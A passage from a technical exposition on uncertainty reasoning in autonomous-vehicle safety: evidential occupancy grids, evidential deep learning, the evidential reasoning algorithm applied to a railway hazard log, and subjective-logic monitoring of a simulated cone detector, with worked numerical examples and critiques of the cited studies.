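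Ageing also erases the map wherever the sensor cannot see. At 5% per scan and ten scans a second, a mass on a hidden cell halves in about 1.4 seconds. Dezert and colleagues therefore advise against ageing for making a lasting map, such as a floor plan. A cap on certainty avoids this problem because it leaves hidden cells unchanged. On a road, though, fading may be more accurate, because a crossing that was empty before a bus blocked the view may not be empty five seconds later. Whether fading makes the car safer depends on the rest of the software. A planner that treats unknown cells as free would drive into cells where a hidden pedestrian had faded from the map.

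### Conflict as a sign of movement

The conflict of 0.56 in the worked cell is useful because it can indicate movement. Julien Moras, Véronique Cherfaoui and Philippe Bonnifait used such conflicts to find moving objects in *Moving Objects Detection by Conflict Analysis in Evidential Grids* (2011). An object may have entered a cell that was free and now appears occupied, or left one that was occupied and now appears free.

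The mass on "unknown" cannot be used for this because, as Berlenko and Krinkin prove, it falls under Dempster's rule with every informative reading, even one that contradicts earlier readings. In the example cell without ageing, it fell from 0.2 to 0.14.

Kurdej, Moras and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing Mobile Object Classification Using Geo-referenced Maps and Evidential Grids*, build the idea into the combination rule. When an object enters a cell, their rule moves the resulting conflict to "moving object", and when an object leaves, it moves the conflict to "unknown", rather than rescaling. For the worked cell without ageing, this gives 0.56 to "moving object", 0.24 to "free", 0.14 to "occupied" by an object of any kind, and 0.06 to "unknown". If the cell then stays occupied with little conflict, a counter gradually shifts mass from moving to stationary objects, so that a parked car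 is no longer treated as moving.

Kurdej and colleagues also treat a digital map as a source of evidence. The map supports "building" where it shows a building, and supports free space, stopped objects or moving objects where it shows a road. Nothing should be driving inside a mapped building, so the rule there works much like Yager's, which moves conflict to "unknown". They tested the method on about 9 kilometres of driving through Paris. In the scene they show, it distinguishes moving cars from stopped objects. They tuned the settings by hand and left the comparison with reference data for later, so they report no error rates.

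Conflict can also reveal an object that the main estimate misses. Dezert and colleagues scanned an office while a person walked around a desk. Dempster's rule without ageing labelled the cells around the person as free, but those cells showed conflict. PCR6 labelled them as occupied. A driving program that used only the most strongly supported state under Dempster's rule would have treated the person's position as free space.

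*Credibilist Occupancy Grids for Vehicle Perception in Dynamic Environments* lists noisy measurements and errors in the car's estimated position as other causes of conflict. If the estimated position is off by half a cell, a reading from a wall can land in the free cell beside the wall, which then appears to move. Berlenko and Krinkin found such conflict in two buildings. They split each building's scans alternately into two sets, made a map from each set and combined the maps. Among cells at the edges of walls and other obstacles, 35% in one building and 13% in the other showed some conflict. Each building's two maps covered the same period, so movement is unlikely to explain most of the conflict.

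Conflict can also be absent when something is moving. While a long lorry passes, the cells under its middle stay occupied from one scan to the next. Ageing also weakens conflict, and halved it in the worked example. *Improved dynamic object detection within evidential grids framework* concludes that conflict alone is not a consistent sign of a moving object. A group of neighbouring cells in which conflict moves steadily in one direction would be stronger evidence than a single cell whose conflict exceeds a threshold.

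### Does the extra mass make a better map?

Berlenko and Krinkin compared Dempster's rule with an ordinary Bayesian grid on lidar scans from an Intel laboratory and a university building in Freiburg. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because researchers chose the sensor settings for each method separately. In their simulation with three robots, the evidential map's boundaries between free and occupied space were at first 12% sharper than the Bayesian map's. After they made a single reading give the same probability under both methods, the evidential map's boundaries were 22% less sharp.

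With matched settings, the Bayesian grid classified 1.8 percentage points more cells correctly in the Intel building and 0.7 points more in Freiburg. In a separate simulation, a route planner found a path for 499 of 500 pairs of start and goal points on either kind of map. In 91% of the cases with a path, the clearance from obstacles differed between the two maps by less than one 10-centimetre cell.

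The small Bayesian advantage depends on how the researchers matched the readings. They converted masses to a probability by splitting the unknown mass evenly between "free" and "occupied". A reading that gives a probability of 0.88 then has masses of 0.76 on "occupied" and 0.24 on "unknown". Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of "occupied" by 7.4 for each such reading. Dempster's rule multiplies the ratio of the two plausibilities by 1 / 0.24, or 4.2, so evidence from repeated readings builds up more slowly. When Berlenko and Krinkin matched the plausibilities instead, the two methods were equally accurate in a simulation with one robot, and Dempster's rule gave slightly sharper boundaries.

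They attribute the Bayesian advantage mainly to how Dempster's rule rescales after a conflict. But rescaling divides every mass in a cell by the same number, so it cannot change which state has more mass or by what ratio. The matching is a more likely explanation.

The two methods are therefore about equally good at deciding whether a well-observed cell is free. The test does not show whether the mass on "unknown" is useful, because it scored only cells with at least three readings in the test scans. These cells made up 13% to 14% of each map and excluded the unobserved areas, where an evidential grid differs most from an ordinary one. Both buildings were also much simpler than a busy road.

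Neither kind of grid shows where a car may drive, because a ditch or a lawn can also be free of obstacles. *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping* therefore adds a separate step that detects the road. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds evidential grids from lidar and radar as input to a controller that uses a neural network to interpret the scene.

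### Networks that output the masses

A camera image lacks the simple physical interpretation of a lidar reading. Sensoy and colleagues proposed evidential deep learning in 2018, in which a neural network learns to output the belief masses directly.

The network gives each possible answer an amount of evidence, which is zero or more. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two answers. If there are K answers, e is the evidence for one of them, and S is K plus all the evidence, then

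belief in that answer = e / S

uncertainty = K / S

Suppose a network that classifies a cell gives 8 units of evidence for "occupied" and none for "free". S is then 10, so the belief in "occupied" is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2, the same masses that Dezert and colleagues assign to a lidar return. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. With 8 units for each answer, the masses are 0.44 for "occupied", 0.44 for "free" and 0.11 for uncertainty, as in the cell with one "occupied" reading and one "free" reading.

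During training, the network adjusts its outputs to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad they are. In the form that Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, analyse, Sensoy's loss has two parts:

loss = expected squared error + λ × distance from the flat distribution

The first part compares probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution with the correct answer, which counts as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the cell is occupied, the expected squared error is 0.04 with 8 units of evidence for "occupied", 0.67 with no evidence, and 1.64 with 8 units for "free". A network that gave 8 units to one answer and was wrong half the time would average 0.84, which is worse than the 0.67 it would get by giving no evidence.

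But the first part of the loss also rewards evidence that favours neither answer. With 100 units of evidence on each side, the expected error is 0.50, compared with 0.67 for no evidence, although both outputs give a probability of 0.5. The second part counteracts this by penalising distributions that are far from flat. The engineers choose its weight, λ, which influences how much evidence the network outputs.

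### Evidence that does not count observations

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. Shen and colleagues prove that in evidential deep learning it need not. For several common losses, an ideal network with unlimited data settles on these parameters:

parameter for an answer = 1 + (true share of that answer) / λ

The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. Sensoy's squared-error loss also leads to a fixed target, though its formula is less simple. In experiments on real data, the networks became more accurate with more training examples, but their reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Bengs and colleagues raised the same problem in 2022, although Shen and colleagues found errors in the earlier proof. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) also criticises the approach. According to Shen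 and colleagues' summary, the uncertainty the networks learn does not match an ideal reference distribution.

This matters if a car combines the network's masses with other evidence. Suppose 90% of the cells that look a certain way in camera images are free, and the network follows the formula. A lidar return then gives 0.8 to "occupied" and 0.2 to "unknown", and the software combines the two with Dempster's rule:

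| λ | Network's masses (free, occupied, unknown) | Combined with the lidar return (free, occupied, unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75, 0.08, 0.17 | 0.38, 0.54, 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.88, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 |

Both rows use the same images and lidar return, but the cell changes from occupied to free because of the training setting λ. An engineer might well choose the smaller λ, because Shen and colleagues found that smaller values improved the detection of unfamiliar images.

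Supporters of evidential deep learning point to its speed, since it needs a single pass through one network while an ensemble has to run several. They also point to its results, and *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* notes that many researchers report leading performance in detecting unfamiliar inputs, resisting deliberately misleading inputs and choosing which examples to label next.

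Those results are compatible with the criticism. To detect unfamiliar images, a network only has to output higher uncertainty for them than for familiar ones, whereas Dempster's rule depends on the actual values. Shen and colleagues accept that the method can detect unfamiliar inputs efficiently. A car could use it as a runtime monitor, with a threshold set from tests, without treating its output as a mass.

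Shen and colleagues also propose a repair, which is to train several networks on different random subsets of the data and then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. With more data, the networks' predictions differ less on familiar inputs, so the reported uncertainty shrinks as it should. The repaired method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and at identifying its own mistakes. The car still needs to run only one network, but training takes more computation.

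Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, repeat the criticism and recommend networks that output sets or intervals of probabilities. In their chart, these networks detect unfamiliar images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles do on a standard image collection. The chart does not include evidential networks, so it does not show how much a car would gain from replacing an evidential network with one of these.

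Another way to avoid the problem is to train on masses derived from physical measurements. Wirges, Stiller and Hartenbach (2018), in *Evidential Occupancy Grid Map Augmentation using Deep Learning*, combine lidar scans from several positions into a detailed evidential map and train networks to predict its masses from a single scan. The mass on "unknown" then has a definite meaning, because it depends on what the lidar observed from all those positions.

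In *EvOcc*, Kälble, Wirges and colleagues (2025) use lidar evidence to train networks that estimate occupied space in three dimensions from camera images. Their training maps represent both unobserved space and contradictory measurements. They score the results by checking what simulated rays would hit. By this measure, their training maps were at least 15.8% better than those of earlier methods, and a network trained on them was at least 5.5% better. These gains are in mapping accuracy. In fog unlike anything in its training data, such a network could still mistake occupied space for free space, and the lidar masses it learned from would not reveal the error.

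## Grading a hazard log with evidential reasoning

The masses from a lidar come from physical measurements, but much of the evidence in a safety case consists of documents that an expert has to judge. One such document is the hazard log, in which engineers record the hazards they have identified and what they have done about each. A safety case may cite the log to support the claim that the engineers have found all the hazards. How far an assessor can trust the log depends partly on who wrote and checked it.

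*An evidential reasoning approach for assessing confidence in safety evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2015) uses evidential reasoning to turn an assessor's answers to such questions into a confidence score. Jian-Bo Yang and Dong-Ling Xu published the algorithm in *On the evidential reasoning algorithm for multiple attribute decision analysis under uncertainty* (2002) and used it there to evaluate motorcycles.

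### Questions for the assessor

An earlier report with the same title, by Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014), divides confidence in a piece of evidence into its trustworthiness and its appropriateness for the claim. Trustworthiness depends on factors such as the people, processes and tools that produced the evidence. The researchers drew the factors from interviews with safety experts and 16 checklists used in aerospace, avionics, railways and defence.

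Their example takes four questions from a railway checklist. Two concern the independence of the people involved, and two concern their competence:

- Did someone other than the log's developer verify it?
- Do the documents name the manager to whom the team reports, so that an assessor can confirm its independence?
- Do records show who attended the hazard identification workshops?
- Is there information on the competency of the personnel?

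The assessor answers each question on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "absolutely", and states how confident they are in the answer. An answer of "yes" with 80% confidence assigns 0.8 to "yes" and leaves 0.2 unknown. An assessor who knows nothing about the team can leave the whole answer unknown.

A prototype tool called EviCA collects the answers and draws the resulting argument. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) count at least 51 diagram elements for each piece of evidence. A safety case that cites 1,000 pieces would need more than 50,000 elements, which the tool can draw, but someone must still answer the questions.

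### The algorithm step by step

Two criteria and two grades are enough to show how the algorithm works. Suppose an assessor rates a team's competence as 80% "high" and leaves 20% unknown, and rates its independence as 60% "high" and 40% "low".

The algorithm first scales the criteria's weights to add up to 1. Here both criteria are equally important, so each has a weight of 0.5. The algorithm then multiplies every belief by the weight of its criterion. Half of each criterion's mass is left over because the criterion has only half the total weight. Competence also has 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 left over because the assessor did not know how to assign 0.2 of the belief.

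| Criterion | High | Low | Left over: assessor does not know | Left over: limited weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Independence | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Next, the algorithm combines the two rows by Dempster's rule, treating both kinds of leftover mass as compatible with any grade. The leftovers for competence add up to 0.6, so the products are:

- high: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50
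- low: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- unknown: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- limited weight: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- contradiction: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

The last step removes the contradiction and the mass left over from limited weight, then divides the remaining masses by their sum, 0.67. This gives 74.6% high, 17.9% low and 7.5% unknown. With more criteria, the algorithm combines them one at a time and removes the limited-weight mass only at the end.

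The two leftovers need separate treatment because a criterion's limited weight does not mean the assessor is ignorant. If the assessor rated both criteria 100% high, the combination would put 0.75 on "high" and 0.25 on limited weight. Removing the 0.25 gives the sensible answer of 100% high. *Multiple-Attribute Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Huynh, Nakamori and colleagues, 2006) describes an older version of the algorithm that had only one kind of leftover. That version only approximated this answer, by scaling up the weights, which could let the most important criterion dominate the result.

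### Why the result differs from an average

Averaging the two ratings would give 70% high, 20% low and 10% unknown. The products above that combine a rating from one criterion with only the limited-weight mass from the other are in the same proportions, at 0.35 for high, 0.10 for low and 0.05 for unknown.

The difference comes from the products in which both criteria contribute a rating. After the algorithm discards the contradiction, these add 0.15 to high, 0.02 to low and nothing to unknown. Most of the 0.15 comes from the agreement on "high", and the rest from pairing the unknown part of the competence rating with the "high" rating for independence.

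This is reasonable if both criteria are evidence about the same quality, because agreement should then strengthen the conclusion, and one source can fill a gap left by another. It is harder to justify if the criteria are separate requirements. For example, the fact that two engineers work independently is not evidence that either is competent, so it should not reduce doubt about their competence.

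The algorithm also exaggerates differences in weight. Suppose competence has a weight of 0.8 and is rated 100% high, while independence has a weight of 0.2 and is rated 100% low. The products are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for high and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for low, which normalize to 94% high and 6% low. A weighted average would give 80% and 20%. An assessor who gives a criterion 20% of the weight may not expect it to have only 6% of the influence. *Nonlinear information aggregation via evidential reasoning in multiattribute decision analysis under uncertainty* (2002), a companion to the original paper, presents this nonlinearity as a feature of the method.

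The weights limit the error from counting the same evidence twice. Huynh and colleagues warn that people rarely verify whether assessments are independent. In the hazard log example, one personnel file might supply both the workshop records and the information on competency. If ten equally weighted questions are each graded 80% high and 20% low, evidential reasoning gives a combined grade of 84.5% high. Dempster's rule without weights would give more than 99.99%.

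### The hazard log's score

In the published example, the assessor answers the four questions with "yes" (80% confident), "absolutely" (100%), "maybe" (50%) and "yes" (80%). All the weights are equal. The algorithm combines the two answers about independence, then the two about competence, and finally the two results:

| | Maybe | Yes | Absolutely | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0% | 36.4% | 54.5% | 9.1% |
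| Competence | 23.1% | 46.2% | 0% | 30.8% |
| Hazard log | 9.9% | 45.2% | 28.1% | 16.8% |
| Plain average of the four answers | 12.5% | 40% | 25% | 22.5% |

Nair and colleagues then convert the hazard log's percentages into words by renaming the grades as levels of confidence, so that "maybe" becomes "medium" and "yes" becomes "high". They take what they call the median, 9.9%, and conclude that confidence in the log is "medium". But 9.9% is only the middle entry in a list of five, and Graydon and Holloway point out that the procedure would give "medium" for every hazard log. The true median is "high", regardless of which grades the unknown 16.8% belongs to.

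Nair and colleagues also use the same 9.9% to rate the assessor's confidence in the assessment as "very low". They define this confidence as the total belief assigned to grades, which is 83.2%, or "very high" on their scale. Both mistakes arise after the algorithm has finished and are easy to correct. If they remain, a manager who reads only the labels will get a much worse impression of the log than the assessor's answers support.

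### Four axioms and what they leave open

Nair and colleagues support their choice of algorithm by citing four axioms that it satisfies. In the form that Huynh and colleagues give, they are:

- Independence: if no criterion has any belief on a grade, the result has none on it.
- Consensus: if every criterion puts 100% on the same grade, so does the result.
- Completeness: if every criterion divides all its belief among the same set of grades, so does the result.
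- Incompleteness: if any criterion has an unknown part, so does the result.

A method that broke these axioms would be hard to defend, but satisfying them does not make a score accurate. Graydon and Holloway observe that a plain average satisfies them too. In the example with two criteria, the average is 70% high and the algorithm's result is 74.6% high, and neither is preferable on the basis of the axioms.

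The average alone is enough to make their point. Their second alternative, taking the lower of the two beliefs for each grade, breaks the completeness axiom. For example, combining a rating of 80% high and 20% low with one of 60% high and 40% low would give 60% high and 20% low, leaving 20% unassigned even though neither rating had an unknown part.

### What 21 experts thought

Nair and colleagues evaluated the method by surveying 21 safety experts, according to Graydon and Holloway. The experts viewed a presentation and then answered questions. Thirteen agreed, four of them strongly, that the method would make assessments of safety evidence more accurate. The other eight were neutral.

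The researchers selected some of the experts personally and recruited the others through LinkedIn. Survey participants sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, and Graydon and Holloway found no sign of measures to prevent this, such as hiding the hypothesis. They also doubt that the experts could have known the answer. Accuracy may depend on how well assessors choose weights and make judgements, and nobody had measured either.

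The survey in the 2014 report had nine respondents and followed the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard questionnaire about whether people find a technology useful and easy to use, and whether they intend to use it. Seven of the nine agreed that they would use the method if their organisation offered it, but the survey did not test the method's accuracy. Researchers could test this by having assessors score old hazard logs without knowing which hazards the engineers had missed, then comparing the scores with what later came to light.

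### Two incompetent engineers

Graydon and Holloway describe a case in which the method gives an absurdly high score. Two safety engineers with a long history of hopeless incompetence work independently, one compiling a hazard log and the other verifying it. A manager has documented their independence, and records show that both attended training. The file also contains plenty of information about their competency, all of which is negative.

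An assessor could truthfully answer "absolutely" to all four questions with full confidence. The log must then receive 100% on the highest grade under the consensus axiom.

The questions may be at fault, since they cover whether records exist instead of what the records show. The method's full template includes a separate claim that the personnel are competent, which an assessor could rate directly.

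But even an honest rating of competence may have little effect on the score. In the 2014 report's example, trustworthiness depends on process (weight 0.6), personnel (0.2) and tools (0.2), and overall confidence depends equally on trustworthiness and appropriateness. If the assessor rates the personnel 100% "very low" and everything else 100% "very high", trustworthiness is 89.5% "very high" and 10.5% "very low". Overall confidence is then 96.4% "very high" and only 3.6% "very low", whereas a weighted average would have put 10% on "very low".

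The report's weights are hypothetical, and an assessor could give personnel more weight. However, any weighted score lets good tools partly compensate for incompetent people. If competence is essential, a "very low" competence rating should stop the assessment, whatever the combined score.

### Separating weight from reliability

In the 2002 algorithm, one number represents both how important a source is and how far other sources can override it. These can differ, as when the only sensor on a critical fuel line is noisy. In 2013 Yang and Xu published the evidential reasoning rule, which gives each source a weight for its importance and a separate reliability for its ability to give a correct assessment. According to *Solving multiple-criteria R&D project selection problems with a data-driven evidential reasoning rule* (2018), the older algorithm is the special case in which each source's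 weight equals its reliability and the weights add up to 1. Dempster's rule is the case in which every source has a reliability of 1.

*Performance Evaluation of Complex Equipment Considering Resume Information* gives the formulas, which amount to:

mass on a grade = weight × belief / (1 + weight − reliability)

leftover mass = (1 − reliability) / (1 + weight − reliability)

The rule combines the sources much as before and removes the leftover mass at the end. Suppose an inspector's report gives 100% belief that a pump is in good condition, while a sensor reading gives 100% belief that it is worn. Both sources have a weight of 0.5, but the inspector's reliability is 0.9 and the sensor's is 0.5. The combined result is 83% good and 17% worn. Doubling the sensor's weight to 1 changes the result to 71% good and 29% worn.

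The rule does not fully separate weight from reliability, because the result depends only on each source's weight divided by 1 minus its reliability. A source with a weight of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as one with a weight of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9. Du and Zhong, in *Generalized combination rule for evidential reasoning approach and Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence*, criticise how the rule handles the two numbers, including what they call "unreliability effectiveness". By the formulas above, a source with a reliability of zero and a weight of 0.5 still keeps a third of its support.

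### Live data from an engine

Keeping weight and reliability separate is still convenient for monitoring, because engineers can fix a sensor's weight in advance and let software update its reliability. In *A New Evidential Reasoning-Based Method for Online Safety Assessment of Complex Systems*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues take both into account while a system operates. They first combine the safety indicators, and their assessment covers the system's history, current state and degradation trend. In *A New Evidential Reasoning Rule-Based Safety Assessment Method With Sensor Reliability*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) object that experts usually set the reliabilities without looking at the sensor data, even though disturbances during operation can make a sensor less reliable.

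Live readings must first be converted into grades. *A Causality-Informed Correlation-Aware Health-State Assessment for Complex Equipment* does this by interpolating between reference values. If the reference temperatures for an engine are 90 °C for "healthy" and 110 °C for "worn", a reading of 95 °C is a quarter of the way between them, so it is graded 75% "healthy" and 25% "worn".

*A New Interval Belief Rule Base Model Based on Hybrid Optimization* uses the evidential reasoning rule to assess the health of diesel engines. A hypothetical example shows how changes in sensor reliability affect such an assessment. The engine has the temperature reading given above and a vibration reading that converts to 20% healthy and 80% worn, and both sensors have a weight of 0.5.

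| Reliability of temperature sensor | Reliability of vibration sensor | Healthy | Worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 61% | 39% |

The readings are the same in every row, but the leading grade changes from "worn" to "healthy" when the vibration sensor becomes less reliable. This could be dangerous if the software treats erratic readings as a sign of an unreliable sensor. A damaged bearing can also make vibration readings erratic, and the software would then reduce the influence of the sensor that was detecting the damage.

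Automatic weights can cause a similar problem. The *Causality-Informed* method bases each indicator's weight on how much it fluctuates. An engine's oil pressure would get little weight if it stayed constant for years, even though a sudden drop might be the most important warning sign.

No row in the table has an unknown part, even where one sensor's reliability has fallen to 0.5, because the rule removes the leftover mass. If two sensors, each with a reliability of only 0.1, both indicate "healthy" with full confidence, the rule gives 100% healthy, whereas Shafer's discounting followed by Dempster's rule gives 19% healthy and 81% unknown.

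*Make evidence theory probabilistic again* (Xu, Yang and Wang, 2025) defends the rule as properly probabilistic and argues that Shafer's discounting is not. The 2018 paper's reason is that discounting moves the leftover mass to "any answer". That objection is hard to reconcile with the example of the two witnesses, each reliable 90% of the time, in which discounting gave the same values as a direct probability calculation.

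The dispute matters little when choosing between grades. *Property Research and Approach Modification of Evidential Reasoning Rule* proves that the rule's beliefs are proportional to those from discounting, so both methods rank the grades in the same order. The dispute matters more when software has to decide whether the sensors are good enough to rely on at all. A safety monitor that uses the evidential reasoning rule should therefore record the leftover mass before the final rescaling removes it.

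## Subjective logic applied to two object detectors

Subjective logic carries the unknown part of an assessment through every calculation and ties its size to the amount of evidence. Jøsang developed it in the late 1990s, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, from elements of Dempster-Shafer theory. Its basic unit is an opinion about a claim. An opinion has a belief (support for the claim), a disbelief (support against it) and an uncertainty (uncommitted support), which add up to 1. It also has a base rate, the probability the claim would have without any evidence.

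The first three numbers are a mass function on "true", "false" and "true or false", so the main addition is the base rate, which Dempster-Shafer theory ignores (Jøsang, 2013, *Subjective Logic*).

### From counts to an opinion

If a system has succeeded r times and failed s times, the opinion that it works is

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, usually 2, and it sets how much evidence is needed to reduce the uncertainty. When a calculation needs a single probability, it adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief:

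probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

A detector that finds 8 objects out of 10 gets a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability is 0.75. If it finds 800 out of 1,000, the uncertainty drops to 0.002 and the probability is 0.80.

Every opinion with some uncertainty is equivalent to a beta distribution with parameters r + base rate × W and s + (1 − base rate) × W. The usual settings add 1 to each count, which corresponds to the even starting distribution in the example of the new distance sensor. For 8 out of 10, 95% of the distribution lies between 0.48 and 0.94, and for 800 out of 1,000, it lies between 0.77 and 0.82. An opinion built from counts is therefore a Bayesian estimate in another notation. Subjective logic adds operators for combining opinions.

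### Combining opinions

Cumulative fusion combines independent evidence about the same claim by adding the counts. Two independent reports that each give a belief of 0.6 in a working brake, and an uncertainty of 0.4, each count as three successes. Together they count as six, so the belief rises to 0.75, compared with 0.84 under Dempster's rule. After ten such reports, the uncertainty is 0.06 under cumulative fusion and 0.0001 under Dempster's rule.

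Like Dempster's rule, cumulative fusion counts a copied report twice. For dependent evidence, subjective logic has averaging fusion, which would leave the belief at 0.6.

Other operators combine opinions about different claims. Conjunction gives an opinion on whether two independent claims are both true, and disjunction on whether at least one is. Deduction derives an opinion about a conclusion from an opinion about a premise. It needs one opinion about the conclusion if the premise is true and another if the premise is false, and it weights them by the belief and disbelief in the premise.

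Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, assign these operators to the links in a safety case. In their example, each step from a true premise to its conclusion has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, the top claim has a belief of only 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14. With more realistic evidence, its belief drops to 0.74, with a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Belief falls with each layer, as it does when engineers multiply probabilities, but here most of the loss becomes uncertainty rather than evidence that the system is unsafe.

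Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real evidence often violates the assumption of independence, for example when several metrics come from one dataset. Engineers must also supply a pair of opinions for every link, which is a lot of work in a large argument.

### A cone detector that is penalised for misses

Herd and Heinemann apply subjective logic to the simulated car that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before operation, its neural network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. Dividing these counts by 2,442, which is their total plus 2, gives a belief of 0.956 and a disbelief of 0.043. The remaining 0.001 is the uncertainty.

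The uncertainty is this small because it depends only on the number of cones. It would be the same if every test image showed one stretch of road on one sunny afternoon. Herd and Heinemann therefore add uncertainty by hand, to allow for what they do not know about the dataset's quality.

The amount of uncertainty they add strongly affects later updates. Suppose they raised the uncertainty to 0.2 and reduced the other two values in proportion, to a belief of 0.77 and a disbelief of 0.03. An uncertainty of 0.2 corresponds to eight observations, so the 2,440 tested cones would count as eight.

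The same 0.2 could also come from eight cones in a dataset that nobody doubts. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, object to quantitative methods because readers cannot tell from a number how it was chosen, and the strength of the knowledge behind it gets lost as the number moves through the argument. They prefer to label each claim true, false or uncertain, using true or false only when the knowledge is strong or when engineers can control the claim as an assumption. But Herd and Heinemann want to represent confidence that changes gradually during operation, and three labels cannot do that.

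While the simulated car drives, its monitor counts a violation of the safety performance indicator (SPI) in any video frame where the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames, the monitor turns the counts into an opinion about the SPI. Seven good frames and three violations give a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

The software then updates the claim about the detector. It first adds the ten frames to the existing evidence by cumulative fusion, then applies a "refuting challenger", an operator that moves some of the belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) introduced this operator as part of its use of subjective logic to represent defeaters, or specific doubts about a claim.

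Herd and Heinemann describe the size of the move as proportional to the belief that the SPI is violated. The simplest formula that fits this description moves a share of the belief equal to the SPI's disbelief, so a disbelief of 0.25 would move a quarter of it. Starting from the opinion with 0.2 uncertainty, one window of ten frames would have these effects:

| Violations in ten frames | After fusion (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) | After the refuting challenger |
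|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.88, 0.02, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.83, 0.07, 0.10 | 0.76, 0.14, 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.73, 0.17, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 |

The row with one violation shows why Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayesian updating. Fusion alone raises the belief from 0.77 to 0.83, because nine good frames outweigh one bad one. They want every violation to reduce confidence at once, since it may mean the claim is false, while an uneventful frame is only weak evidence for it.

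They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the SPI dropped, and belief in the claim dropped with it. Both then recovered slowly. By the end of the drive, the opinion had less uncertainty than at the start, but also less belief. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. More uncertainty remained after a short night drive because it supplied few frames.

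The opinions moved in the intended directions, but this follows largely from how the operators work. The test does not compare the final opinions with the detector's true performance, so it gives no reason to prefer this penalty to a penalty half or twice as large.

### What the penalty costs

Unlike a Bayesian estimate, the penalised opinion does not approach the true success rate as evidence accumulates. If one frame in every ten is a violation, plain counting gives a belief of 0.90 after 1,000 frames. The simple penalty formula gives a belief of 0.10, which is still falling, with an uncertainty of only 0.002. The same would eventually happen with one violation in 1,000 frames, because each violation removes a fixed share of the accumulated belief, including belief from much earlier frames.

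The opinion also depends on the order of the windows. Suppose the car records nine windows without violations and one in which half the frames are violations. The belief ends at 0.89 if the bad window comes first and at 0.54 if it comes last. This may be useful in a warning signal, since a recent failure is better evidence of the car's present condition. But it makes the belief harder to interpret as confidence in the claim, because the same windows in a different order can produce a very different opinion.

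Recovery is slowest for claims with the most test evidence. If Herd and Heinemann had kept the original uncertainty of 0.001, a single violation would cut the belief from 0.956 to 0.876. The car would then need 443 windows without a violation to regain the lost belief, because ten more good frames barely change an opinion based on thousands of observations. Adding uncertainty at the start avoids this but discards most of the weight of the tests.

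Herd and Heinemann suggest ageing the evidence when no new data arrive, and acting only when a drop in confidence persists. Ageing at every update would also stop the belief from drifting towards zero. One could also keep both a plain count to estimate how well the detector works and a penalised opinion to trigger a response.

The method also assumes that the windows are independent. At ten frames a second, each window covers one second, but the same cones may stay in view for several seconds. If 50 consecutive frames amount to one observation, 1,000 good frames count as only 20 observations, and an opinion based on them alone should have an uncertainty of 0.09 instead of 0.002. Violations can also repeat across windows, so one row of hidden cones could trigger five penalties for a single event. Herd and Heinemann plan to model this correlation in later work.

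A simpler problem is that the monitor counts a frame with no cones in range as a success. One hundred frames of empty road would therefore raise the belief in the example from 0.77 to 0.98, although the detector had nothing to detect. Excluding such frames would fix this.

The evidence from before operation counted single cones, while the evidence during operation counts whole frames, so the two are not equivalent even when the frames contain cones. A detector that misses 20% of cones, each independently, would pass in 82% of frames with four cones and in 97% of frames with ten. Adding good frames to the count of detected cones can therefore raise the belief well above the share of cones that the detector finds.

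On a real road, the monitor would also need another way to identify cones the detector missed. The simulator provides the position of every cone, but a car would need a second sensor or people to label the recordings later.

### One opinion for each driving situation

A single opinion covers the cone detector in all conditions, so good results at noon also raise confidence in it at midnight. CUBICS, a method Herd and colleagues tested on a large set of driving images, keeps a separate opinion for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. It updates these opinions by counting, without a penalty. The evidence can come from a detector that runs in a car without controlling it, so its mistakes do no harm.

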